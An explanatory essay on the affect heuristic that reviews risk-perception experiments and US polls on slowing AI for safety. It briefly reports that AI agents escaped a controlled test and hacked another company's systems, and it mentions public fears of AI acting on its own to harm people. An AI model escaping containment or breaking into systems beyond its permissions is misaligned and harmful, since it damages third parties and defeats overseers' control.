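# The affect heuristic and public trade-offs between AI's benefits and catastrophic risk

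## Judging risk and benefit: the puzzle and what it means for AI

When pollsters ask people to choose between developing artificial intelligence (AI) quickly and developing it safely, most choose safety, even if breakthroughs then come later. This kind of question, which makes respondents give up some of one good to get more of another, is called a trade-off question. Psychologists who study risk have reason to doubt that everyone who chooses safety has weighed AI's benefits against its risks. They have often found that people who think a technology is fairly safe also think it is useful, and vice versa, while those who think it is dangerous see less use in it. The leading explanation is the affect heuristic, a shortcut in which people judge both the risk and the benefit of a thing from one overall feeling about it. If that explanation holds for AI, some of the people who want to slow it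 down may rate its benefits lower because they dislike it.

Affect here means the feeling that something is good or bad, which is quicker and milder than an emotion such as fear. In *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (2005), Slovic, Peters and colleagues call it a "faint whisper of emotion" and note how fast a feeling arrives with the word "treasure" or the word "hate". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves effort. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues propose that people attach good and bad tags to their mental images of things and consult these tags when they need to make a judgment. This is easier than listing pros and cons, especially when the question is complex or mental resources are limited. Few people who answer a poll about AI have the time or knowledge to work through its likely effects, so they are probably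 inclined to use this shortcut. It won't necessarily mislead them. Slovic and colleagues point out that gut feeling told people whether an animal was safe to approach long before anyone had a theory of probability.

Slovic and colleagues describe dread, the sense that a hazard is uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, as the major determinant of how the public perceives and accepts risk across a wide range of hazards. Catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or extinction, closely matches that description.

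### From accident records to ratings

The research that led to the affect heuristic started with accident statistics. In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr asked how much risk a society will accept in return for a given benefit. He reasoned that society had already found acceptable balances by trial, error and correction, so researchers could find them in the historical record. Preferences inferred from behaviour in this way are called revealed preferences. Starr compared miners' accident rates with their wages, then did something similar for activities such as motoring, commercial flying and the use of electric power.

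He found that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. People seemed to use the ordinary risk of dying from disease as a yardstick for other risks. The acceptable risk also seemed to rise with roughly the third power of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry about eight times the risk.

These results did not hold up when Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalyzed the same data in *Revealed Preferences*. They fitted their own curves to Starr's points and got an exponent of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about 6 for involuntary ones. The involuntary curve was based on four points, and Starr had assigned no benefit to one of them, natural hazards. For the miners, Otway and Cohen subtracted the two dollars an hour that they took to be pay for the basic work, leaving only the pay for danger, and the cubic relation became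 roughly linear. The benefit figures also depended on the method used. Starr valued electric power at about $1,000 per person per year, while another, equally defensible method gave about $100.

Otway and Cohen also objected that people act on how large they believe a risk or benefit to be, while accident records show only the actual level of the risk. Better data would not solve this problem, because learning what people believed when they accepted a risk required asking them.

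In 1978, Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 people to rate 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. The participants were recruited in Oregon through the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation. Some judged only benefits and others only risks. Fox-Glassman and Weber later repeated the study and reproduced its instructions in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016). The benefit group had to count every kind of benefit, including jobs, money, enjoyment and health, and ignore risk. When rating swimming, for example, they were to disregard the fact that swimmers sometimes drown and judge "the gross benefits, not the net benefits". The risk group had to consider only deaths and ignore benefits. Participants gave the least beneficial or least risky item a 10 and scaled the others against it, so a 20 meant twice as beneficial or twice as risky.

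Fischhoff and colleagues found little systematic relation between the risk and the benefit that people saw in an item. If people's beliefs had followed Starr's pattern, they would have seen more benefit in the riskier items.

Judged benefit was, however, related to how much risk the participants would *accept*. They judged whether each item should be safer (about half of the judgments), was about right (40%) or could be riskier (10%), and said by what factor its risk should change. Dividing each item's judged risk by this factor gave an acceptable level of risk, which rose modestly with judged benefit. The correlation was 0.42 using the factors from participants who had rated risks and 0.31 using those from participants who had rated benefits. (A correlation runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no linear relation.) So the people in Oregon saw no particular link between how dangerous things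 were and how useful they were, but they made a roughly sensible trade-off in being willing to tolerate somewhat more danger from the more useful things.

The part of this result about trading risk for benefit has not held up well. Fox-Glassman and Weber ran their version online in 2013 with a more varied group of 75 Americans. People ranked the items in nearly the same order as 35 years earlier, with rank correlations between the two studies of 0.91 for benefits and 0.83 for risks. Judged risk and judged benefit were again unrelated. But the link between benefit and acceptable risk had disappeared, and the two correlations were now slightly negative and not statistically significant. Handguns got the highest risk score, 77, and a benefit score of 26, yet the typical participant wanted the risk from handguns left about where it was.

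Participants in the same study rated every item on nine seven-point scales, and nuclear power and bicycles scored very differently on the scales associated with dread. Nuclear power scored 5.97 and bicycles 2.33 on a scale from killing one person at a time to killing many at once. On gut-level dread, the scores were 5.28 and 1.61. On control, where a low score means that skill and care will not save you, nuclear power scored 2.19 and bicycles 5.42. AI was not on the list, so we can only place it on these scales by analogy, but a system that might escape human control would presumably score closer to nuclear power than to bicycles.

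### The inverse relation

Later authors, including Slovic, often overstate the 1978 study's findings by citing it as the discovery that people see risk and benefit as negatively related. Other work showed this inverse relation clearly, and Alhakami and Slovic (1994) connected it to feeling in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*. They had people rate activities such as using pesticides on scales such as good–bad and nice–awful, and found that the inverse relation was linked to the strength of the good or bad feeling. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, while people who disliked it did the reverse. This correlation doesn't show whether the feeling or the judgments came first, which experiments in 2000 and 2021 set out to determine.

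A team planning a new, larger replication argued to its reviewers, before collecting any data, that the two original-style studies had too little data to detect the relation between risk and benefit that others kept finding (*Reply to decision letter #176*). Both studies averaged the ratings of each item and then looked for a correlation across the 30 averages. With 30 points, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 in either direction to pass the usual test of significance. The team planned to recruit about 1,000 people, keep 14 of the original items, and have a third of the participants rate both risk and benefit, so that each person's two answers could be compared. They predicted a negative correlation. The small number of data points may well explain some of the earlier failure, but probably not all of it, since the correlation that Fox-Glassman and Weber observed was almost exactly zero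 and, if anything, slightly positive.

The new design also shows that "inverse relation" can mean two things. It can mean that, across a list of hazards, those with high risk scores have low benefit scores, or that, among people judging one hazard, the people who see more risk also see less benefit. The second meaning applies to a poll about AI, which covers one technology and many people. A study in which each person judges only risk or only benefit cannot detect this second relation.

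Either way, the inverse pattern is odd, because nothing seems to require it. The fun of roller skating and the broken wrist have different causes. Finucane and colleagues even argue that risk and benefit should rise together across the activities a society permits. Very useful things may be safe or dangerous, but things of little use are seldom very dangerous, because governments ban the ones that are.

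For example, suppose there are four inventions: one useful and dangerous, one useful and safe, one useless and safe, and one useless and dangerous. Across the four, usefulness and danger are uncorrelated. Banning the useless and dangerous one leaves three, and the only dangerous invention among them is useful. The correlation between usefulness and danger rises from 0 to +0.5, although none of the inventions has changed.

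The filter is imperfect. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants gave smoking the lowest benefit score on the list, 13, and a risk score of 56, yet cigarettes are legal. The filter also works slowly, and on things that have been around long enough for people to learn what they do, so it is a poor guide to something as new as AI. It supports a fairly modest claim, that a person who looked carefully at the facts would have no general reason to expect dangerous things to be useless. With AI there is some reason to expect the opposite, since a more capable system could do both more good and more harm.

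### Estimates and weights

None of this yet tells us whether somebody who wants AI slowed down has made a mistake. For that it helps to write the choice out. Fox-Glassman and Weber describe a formula that decision researchers use for risky choices of all kinds, in which a person's willingness to take a risk equals the benefit they perceive minus *b* times the risk they perceive. The number *b* is the person's attitude to risk: how much benefit it takes to make up for one unit of risk. Giving benefit a multiplier of its own makes the two halves match:

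score = (benefit weight × benefit estimate) − (risk weight × risk estimate)

An estimate is how large a person believes the benefit or the risk to be. A weight is how much the person cares about each unit of it when comparing the two. A positive score means "go ahead", and a negative score means "slow down". The old *b* is the risk weight divided by the benefit weight.

Consider two people, Ann and Ben, who answer the same trade-off question about AI. The units are arbitrary.

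| | Benefit estimate | Risk estimate | Benefit weight | Risk weight | Score | Score if the benefit estimate is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 | −4 | −4 |
| Ben | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 | −3 | +2 |

Both scores are negative, so Ann and Ben both tell a pollster "slow down". Ann thinks AI will do a great deal of good and puts the risk at half the size of the benefit, but she cares three times as much about a unit of risk as about a unit of benefit. Ben cares equally about both but thinks AI will do little good and a lot of harm. Suppose the true benefit is 8 and someone convinces them both of it. Ann already believed it, so her answer stays the same. Ben's score rises to +2 and he changes his answer.

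If dislike of AI pushed Ben's benefit estimate down to 3, his error is an example of affective distortion, an error in an estimate caused by liking or disliking the thing judged. But the table would look the same if he were wrong for another reason, such as never having heard what AI can do. The affect heuristic also predicts that his dislike makes his risk estimate too high. If the true risk were 4, correcting both estimates would take him to +4.

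Ann's choice is a coherent trade-off because it follows from her estimates and weights, and would change if they did. With her current weights, she would want to go ahead if she came to think the benefit was larger than 12 or the risk smaller than about 2.7. Someone who said "slow down" whatever the numbers were would be unlike both Ann and Ben, and it would be hard to say that they were making a trade-off.

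Dread could affect Ann's beliefs or her values. It might make her think a catastrophe is more likely than it is, which is a factual mistake. Or it might be part of why she cares more about a death in a catastrophe that nobody can control than about a death on the road. Whether that is a mistake is a question about values, which evidence about AI's benefits can't answer.

The distortion can also run the other way. Imagine Cara, who loves AI, weighs risk and benefit equally, and puts the benefit at 9 and the risk at 2. Her score is +7, so she wants to go ahead. If her enthusiasm has raised her benefit estimate and lowered her risk estimate, and the true values are 8 and 4, her score falls to +4 and she still wants to go ahead. With Ann's weights, the same correction would take her from +3 to −4, and she would no longer want to go ahead. Correcting everyone's estimates would therefore win some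 people over to faster development and turn others against it, and whether the majority for caution grew or shrank would depend on how many people were in each group.

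## What majorities choose when polls set AI's benefits against its dangers

Pollsters usually ask about the speed of AI in one of two ways. Some ask whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. Others ask people to weigh safety against possible drawbacks, such as later breakthroughs or a smaller lead over China. All the polls below surveyed Americans, so they don't show how people elsewhere would choose. None asked people whether they would give up a medical cure or a sum of money for safety.

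### The pace of AI when safety has no price

Most Americans say AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, reports that 63% held this view, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were not sure. In a poll with *The Economist* on 9–11 May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought the pace was too fast, 27% about right and 2% too slow. Three weeks later, YouGov (2026) asked a similar question and got 65%, 22% and 1%, respectively.

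The fall from 71% to 65% probably has more to do with undecided people than with changed minds. The three figures from early May add up to 100%, leaving nobody undecided, while the later ones add up to 88%. Among people who gave an opinion, 74% in the later poll said AI was advancing too quickly, and the same calculation for Pew gives 75%. Pollsters who make it easy to say "not sure" will report smaller majorities, so a gap of a few points between two polls means little. The lowest recent figure comes from a January 2026 Fox News poll of voters, in which 59% thought AI was moving too quickly, 33% thought the pace was right and 6% thought it was too slow, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

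All of these polls predate the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. By September, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Pew had found almost the same share saying "too quickly" in February.

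If people's choices follow from their estimates, news that makes AI look more dangerous should push some of them towards caution. The polls could still show only a small change, because a question with three possible answers only detects people who move from one answer to another. Ann, the imaginary respondent with a score of −4, wanted to slow AI down. If the summer's news had raised her risk estimate from 4 to 5, her score would have dropped to −7, but she would have given the same answer. The organisations also worded their questions differently, so they could easily have missed a real shift of a few points.

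The gap between the parties looked wider in September. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 77% and 68% in YouGov's early May poll. President Trump had by then come out against slowing down, and some Republicans may have followed him. If so, the pace question partly measures how people feel about Trump.

The question also doesn't show what people are afraid of. The Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, for a story in the Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). His main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own, but he also brought up robots killing everybody, as in *The Terminator*. In the same poll, about 8 in 10 people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said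 the same about protecting workers. Someone like Theusch might answer "too fast" because of either concern.

YouGov's later poll also asked people whether they agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. Only 22% agreed, and 50% disagreed. Since 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, and the 65% and 50% add up to 115%, at least 15% of respondents must have said this while disagreeing that superintelligence would kill everyone. They may still have thought there was some chance of it, which would be reason enough for caution.

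By the same arithmetic, at least 30% of respondents said AI was advancing too quickly and also agreed with Google chief executive Sundar Pichai's prediction that AI will let people do things in ways nobody can yet imagine. That is nearly half of those who wanted a slower pace. These people can't think AI is trivial, but the prediction is vague enough that someone alarmed by AI could also agree with it.

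### What people give up for safety

In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% of respondents wanted companies to take their time with AI and "get it right the first time", even if that delayed breakthroughs, according to Axios' *Americans to business*. The other 23% wanted fast development that would bring breakthroughs sooner, even with some mistakes. A majority of every generation preferred the slow option: 91% of baby boomers, 77% of Generation X, 63% of millennials and 74% of Generation Z.

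Gallup ran a survey in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on America's technological rivalry with China. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted the government to keep its rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI then advanced more slowly. Only 9% prioritized the fastest possible development, even if that meant weaker rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for keeping the rules was highest among Democrats, at 88%, compared with 79% of Republicans and independents.

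Several pollsters have asked people to weigh caution against the race with China or other countries, probably because that race is a common argument for hurrying. Early polling by the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that advocates more cautious AI development, found in 2023 that 82% of Americans preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. In June 2024 the institute asked 1,040 people to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach" and "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose the careful approach.

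The polling firm Change Research asked registered voters similar questions in March 2025 and April 2026. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of the 2,299 voters in the first poll wanted stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive globally. A majority of the 2,702 voters in the second poll wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Republicans were less enthusiastic than Democrats and independents, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it.

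In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 8 in 10 favoured a careful approach to AI development to manage potential risks to the United States, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In the most recent such poll, Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online in the four days up to 20 September 2026, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents. In that survey, 73% said it was more important for the United States to ensure that AI is developed safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

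People who choose safety over the race generally still care about the race. In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted to keep the safety rules, so at least 59% of adults held both views. Change Research's 2025 poll also found majorities for maintaining America's lead and for slowing China's AI development. The cautious majority therefore generally sees some value in what it is giving up. How much is unclear, because a person can call the lead important and still think that losing it would do little harm.

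CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a poll, published in September 2026, in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but people were also optimistic about the scientific advances AI might bring.

### Wording and sponsors

Some of these questions make the safe answer very hard to reject. In the Axios Harris poll, the slow option includes getting AI right and the fast option includes making mistakes, so respondents don't have to judge whether going slowly would make AI safer. The slow option also sacrifices fairly little, since it only delays breakthroughs.

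The AI Policy Institute went further in a 2024 poll, describing the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Someone who chose that option may have been thinking mainly about terrorists and may not have had a strong view about the pace of AI in general.

Gallup's question combined AI safety with data security. In Pew's survey, 71% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure, so concern about data security alone could have led many people to support rules even if they had never thought about catastrophic AI risk. Gallup also asked about "maintaining" rules without saying which ones, and respondents may have imagined anything from a privacy law to a licence for building powerful models.

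The problem with the Reuters/Ipsos question is that respondents chose the more important of two goals without being told that pursuing one would set back the other. A person could choose safety while believing that the United States would stay ahead anyway. The Fox News options, at least as Balara describes them, also don't mention a downside to caution. Change Research presented the trade-off more directly, because its respondents had to accept that stricter rules might cause the country to lose its lead.

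Fox and Reuters/Ipsos have also asked about AI's speed in another way, and the results suggest that "careful" and "safe" are more popular than "slow". In the September poll, 73% put safe and responsible development ahead of staying ahead, but only 55% said that slowing AI down would be a good thing. Another 13% said it would be a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer. In Fox's December poll, 8 in 10 favored a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement, but in January only 59% told Fox that AI was moving too quickly and only 6% that it was moving too slowly. Many people on both sides of the two-option question were evidently fairly content with the current pace, which wasn't one of the options.

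The trade-off questions produce majorities of 73% to 80% for caution, while the plain pace questions produce 59% to 71%. Taken at face value, more people choose caution when it means giving up some of AI's benefits than when the question mentions no sacrifice. That would be strange if respondents were weighing what they would gain and lose, but it makes sense if they were responding to attractive words or to the lack of a middle option.

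Sponsorship is a smaller worry, because support for safety is also high in polls that advocates of caution didn't pay for. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for caution and wrote questions that favoured it, so its figures deserve the most suspicion. But the Special Competitive Studies Project has good reason to want public support for winning the AI race, and its survey with Gallup produced the largest lead for safety of any trade-off question from 2025 or 2026. Fox News commissions its polls jointly from a Democratic and a Republican firm, and they found much the same result.

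### Whether the majority shrinks when the price rises

If people were weighing what they give up, we would expect fewer to choose safety when it means giving up more. The table compares the four recent trade-off polls with published overall percentages. Only Gallup's had many undecided respondents, so the last column counts only people who picked a side.

| Price of safety | Poll | Reported by | Safety | Speed | Safety, among those who chose |
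|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower development | Gallup, 2025 | Vigers and Lall | 80% | 9% | 90% |
| Later breakthroughs | Harris, 2025 | Axios | 77% | 23% | 77% |
| Falling behind countries like China | Fox News, December 2025 | Balara | about 80% | about 20% | about 80% |
| Falling behind the rest of the world | Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | The Straits Times | 73% | 23% | 76% |

The last three rows are very close, so it seems to matter little whether the loss named is breakthroughs or ground in the international race. Gallup's 90% stands out, perhaps because its question mentioned slower development but no particular loss that would follow. Naming a loss may take ten points or more off the majority. But Gallup's fast option also meant giving up rules on data security, which may have put some people off. The pollster, date and wording differ in every row, so there is no way to tell these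 explanations apart.

It is also unclear which sacrifice is the largest, since some people would think losing the lead to China is far worse than waiting longer for a medical breakthrough, and others would think the opposite. To find out whether the majority shrinks as the sacrifice grows, a pollster would have to keep the wording fixed and change only the size of the sacrifice, for example by telling one random group that safety would delay breakthroughs by a year and another that it would delay them by twenty. None of these polls did that.

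Similar totals can also hide differences between age groups. In the Axios Harris poll, older people were the most cautious, and in YouGov's early May poll 79% of people aged 65 and over said AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30. In the Fox poll, voters under 30 leaned more towards caution and those 65 and over leaned more towards speed. Perhaps older voters will wait for breakthroughs but don't want to fall behind China, in which case their choice does depend on what caution would sacrifice. But young people may also have soured on AI between the polls. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 47% of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. In September 2026, AP-NORC also found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, using a question that didn't mention any sacrifice. YouGov's May result doesn't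 fit the idea that young people have soured on AI very well.

More fundamentally, the questions don't state how likely or how large the benefits and dangers are. Suppose, for illustration, that AI would save a million lives a year, that going slowly would delay this by five years, so that five million people would die, and that a catastrophe would kill eight billion. Someone who cares equally about every life should choose to go slowly if it would cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 5 million divided by 8 billion, or 1 in 1,600. If it would cut the chance by only 1 in 100,000, they should choose to go fast. So a person can think that AI will do enormous good, have no special aversion to catastrophes, and still reasonably want it slowed down. Whether that describes many of the 77% in the Axios Harris poll depends on numbers that the poll didn't provide or ask for.

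Ann and Ben would both have been among that 77%. A two-option question can't distinguish them from each other or from someone who just liked the phrase "get it right".

In Gallup's survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, 30% of people who wanted to keep the safety rules trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 56% of those who wanted maximum speed. Trust gives some indication of how people feel about AI, and the affect heuristic predicts that people who feel good about it will see less need for rules. But distrust is also a sensible reason to want rules.

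But distrust can't explain the whole majority. Some 31% of all adults trusted AI at least somewhat. Of the 80% who wanted the rules, 30% trusted AI, which is 24% of all adults. So roughly three quarters of the people who trusted AI chose safety over speed.

The Reuters/Ipsos poll found a similar pattern. Only 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, while 73% put safety ahead of the race, so at least 34% chose safety without calling AI's impact negative. Most of them didn't call it positive either, since only 11% of the sample did. The other half of the sample were unsure or didn't answer. People can feel uneasy about AI without being ready to say it is doing harm.

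## The view that feeling distorts the estimates

On one view of the polls, the unease that many Americans feel about AI is enough to lower their estimates of its benefits. People who take this view think that hardly anyone has worked out how much good AI will do, so most people answer pollsters according to how they feel about it. A person who dreads AI will then underestimate its benefits, and will agree to slow it down partly because there seems to be little to lose. This would explain why the majority for caution was about the same size whether the pollster mentioned delayed breakthroughs or a lost lead over China, since neither loss looks large to someone who expects little from AI. People can hold this view without thinking that AI is safe or that the cautious majority is stupid.

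### How a feeling turns into an estimate

Slovic and colleagues build on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's argument that thought consists largely of images, which for him included symbols as well as pictures. In his account, experience marks these images over a lifetime with good or bad feelings of varying strength. A bad marker on the image of a future event works like an alarm, and a good one works like a beacon. Slovic and colleagues use the term "affect pool" for all the markers a person connects with a thing, including those the person isn't aware of.

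Suppose a pollster asks a man about artificial intelligence, and he thinks of a killer robot from a film, a news story about layoffs and a chatbot that once helped him write a letter. The first two images feel bad and the third feels good, so his overall impression is somewhat bad. He relies on that impression when the pollster asks him to rate AI's risks and its usefulness, so he rates the risks high and the usefulness low. His answers are consistent because both come from the same impression. They would be just as consistent if AI were about to cure cancer, because he hasn't thought about new medicines.

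Feeling can distort people's estimates of risk and benefit only if it comes first. If people made the estimates first and then came to like or dislike the thing, the feeling would only sum up those estimates. Finucane and colleagues take the idea that feeling comes first from the psychologist Robert Zajonc, who argued in 1980 that a feeling is often a person's first reaction to something and guides the thinking that follows. In one of his examples, people buy the car they like and find the reasons afterwards.

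There hasn't been an AI catastrophe, so people's images of one can't come from experience. The AI researcher Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter on the biases that affect judgments of global risks, complained that many journalists writing about AI cited the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. He thought that people knew the films were fiction but remembered them much like a past event that could happen again. If he was right, some of the public's dread of AI comes from films.

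Images can also sway professionals who have the numbers in front of them. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists decided whether to discharge a mental patient. Among those told that 20 out of every 100 patients like him would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge him. Among those given the same risk as a 20% chance, only 21% refused. Follow-up studies suggested that the first wording made readers picture a violent man, while the second made them picture one person who would probably harm nobody.

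### Rating hazards against a clock

People who see more risk in the things they find less useful may be thinking carefully rather than relying on feeling. When asked about risk or benefit alone, they might give a net judgment that reflects the balance of the two. Finucane and colleagues reasoned that careful thinking takes time, so people who have to hurry should rely more on their feelings, and the inverse relation between their risk and benefit ratings should become stronger.

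The researchers tested 54 first-year psychology students at the University of Western Australia. The students rated 23 items, including cars, chemical plants and nuclear power, on one seven-point scale for risk to Australian society and another for benefit. They rated every item on one scale before moving to the other. For 28 randomly assigned students, an on-screen clock ran down from green to red in 5.2 seconds for each item. When time ran out, a yellow sign told them to click immediately, and the computer beeped until they did. The other 26 students had no time limit.

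The team measured the correlation between risk and benefit in several ways, and it was more negative under time pressure each time.

| How the ratings were compared | With the clock | Without the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Across the 23 items, using each group's average ratings | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| The same, leaving out cigarettes and solar power | −0.69 | −0.62 |
| Across items, within one student (average of all students) | −0.45 | −0.33 |
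| Across students, for one item (average of all items) | −0.37 | −0.12 |

Time pressure barely changed the group averages, with or without cigarettes and solar power, whose extreme ratings heavily influenced the result. Individual students also tended to see less benefit in the items they thought riskier. This tendency was stronger among those who had to hurry, but the difference only approached statistical significance. Time pressure made the most difference when the team looked at each item separately and checked whether the students who thought it riskier also thought it less useful. This is the comparison closest to a poll about AI. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation between perceived risk and benefit was 0.07 without time pressure and −0.71 with it.

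With fewer than 30 students in each group, the correlations for single items are very rough. Only five of the 23 items showed a significant difference between the groups, and nuclear power, probably the item most like AI, was not one of them (−0.30 with the clock and −0.07 without). The typical correlation was also fairly weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one rating that a straight line could predict from the other, which is about 14% for the hurried students (−0.37) and about 1% for the others (−0.12). So even among the hurried students, most of the variation in how useful they thought a thing was could not be predicted this way from how dangerous they thought it was.

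The time limit also cut thinking time by only about a fifth. The hurried students spent about 101 seconds on the risk ratings and the others about 127 seconds, or roughly 4.4 and 5.5 seconds an item. The experiment therefore compared hurried judgments with slightly less hurried ones, and it does not show whether much longer thought would remove the inverse relation.

Poll respondents are probably closer to the hurried students than to people who have an hour to think. Finucane and colleagues found that even their unhurried Australian students showed a weaker inverse relation than the Americans in the 1994 study by Alhakami and Slovic. They suggested that the Americans had felt short of time because they were working quickly through the ratings in a longer experiment, though they also thought that Australians and Americans might see hazards differently. Someone who reaches a question about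 AI partway through a long online survey is in much the same position as those Americans.

### Messages about one side only

The second experiment was a more direct test. Finucane and colleagues had students at the University of Oregon rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short message about each, and then rate them again. One group read that the risks of all three technologies were high, a second that the risks were low, a third that the benefits were high and a fourth that the benefits were low. The paper gives the number of students as both 213 and 219, but the group sizes add up to 219.

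The low-risk group, for example, read that the nuclear industry's accident rate was comparable with that of other electricity-producing industries, that federal regulators worked at every plant, and that the accident at Three Mile Island had harmed nobody's health. They read nothing about the benefits of nuclear power, so they had no logical reason to change their minds about them. People who judged risk and benefit separately would lower only their risk rating, while people who relied on a single feeling would like nuclear power a little more and raise their benefit rating too.

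The students' average risk rating for nuclear power fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02. The benefit rating rose by 0.77 points, nearly as much as the risk rating fell (0.87 points).

This leads people who weigh risk against benefit to count the same news almost twice. Before the message, the group's score for nuclear power, benefit minus risk with equal weights, was 5.25 − 7.48 = −2.23. If the students had changed only their risk rating, the score would have risen to 5.25 − 6.61 = −1.36. It actually rose to 6.02 − 6.61 = −0.59, because they also raised their benefit rating, though nobody had told them anything about benefits. If the affect heuristic applies to AI, bad news about it would also count twice. An incident in which AI agents escape a test would raise people's estimates of the danger, as it probably should, but would also lower their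 estimates of what AI can do for medicine, which the incident has little to do with.

For each of the twelve combinations of technology and message, Finucane and colleagues calculated how strongly the message changed the rating it addressed, either risk or benefit, and how strongly it changed the other. The correlation between the two sets of changes was −0.75, so messages that raised one rating generally lowered the other. The exceptions were the low-benefit messages about nuclear power and food preservatives, which did not have the predicted effect on judged risk.

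The correlation looks strong partly because each of the twelve points averages more than 50 people. Individual students were much less predictable. The 219 students read three messages each, for a total of 657 attempts to change a rating. Half of these attempts worked, a third changed nothing, and 16% moved the rating the wrong way. Among the 331 attempts that worked, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%. Fewer than a quarter of all attempts produced both the intended change and the predicted change in the other rating.

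The affect heuristic is therefore a tendency in groups. If a group dislikes AI, it is reasonable to suspect that its average estimate of AI's benefits is too low. But many of the students didn't behave as the theory predicts, so it would be a mistake to assume the same about any one person who wants AI slowed down.

### Repeating the experiment

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with the original messages and many more people. They published their plans before collecting the data, recruited 806 people in the United States and 1,008 in the United Kingdom, and after exclusions analysed the answers of 776 from each country. The original finding held up, and the correlation across the twelve cases was slightly stronger than in 2000, at −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one.

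They also used a better analysis, which accounted for each person having rated three technologies. The table shows how each kind of message changed the rating it didn't address.

| Message | Other rating | Predicted change | Average change, in points out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
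| The benefit is low | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |

Three of the four messages worked as the affect heuristic predicts. The fourth, which said that a technology had few benefits, lowered people's benefit ratings but did not make them think the technology more dangerous. If anything, they thought it very slightly safer. Efendic and colleagues suggest that information about risk may stir up more feeling than information about benefit, and that people may half-recognise that useless things are seldom very dangerous.

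This failure only slightly weakens the argument about AI, which depends on dread lowering judged benefit and enthusiasm lowering judged risk. The first was the largest effect in the table, and the second was smaller but still clear. The failure does suggest that hearing AI dismissed as useless hype won't make people more afraid of it.

A more serious gap is that neither team measured how people felt about the technologies. The experiments show that changing a person's mind about risk can change their mind about benefit, and feeling could connect the two. But Efendic and colleagues say they haven't shown that feeling is the cause, and they leave open other explanations, such as that people take "risky" and "beneficial" to mean little more than "bad" and "good".

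The researchers came closest to measuring affect when they asked the American participants how pleasant they felt at the time. People in better moods showed a somewhat stronger inverse relation, perhaps because happy people rely more on mental shortcuts. But this was a general mood unrelated to nuclear power, and few participants were in a bad mood. Other researchers had earlier put people in a bad mood and found that this also strengthened the inverse relation. These results leave the effect of mood unclear and provide little evidence about the effect of disliking a particular technology.

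Another well-known finding about feeling and risk has held up less well. Slovic and colleagues argue that when an outcome arouses strong feelings, people respond to the mere possibility of it and give too little attention to how likely it is. They cite experiments published in 2001 by Rottenstreich and Hsee, in which the appeal of an emotionally powerful outcome hardly depended on whether its probability was 99% or 1%. The same theory predicts that people will favour an emotionally attractive option more when it is uncertain than when it is guaranteed. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this work, which was part of Many Labs 2, a 2018 project that retested psychological findings across many samples. The researchers found a very small difference in the opposite direction (a standardised effect of −0.08, where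 psychologists usually call 0.2 small).

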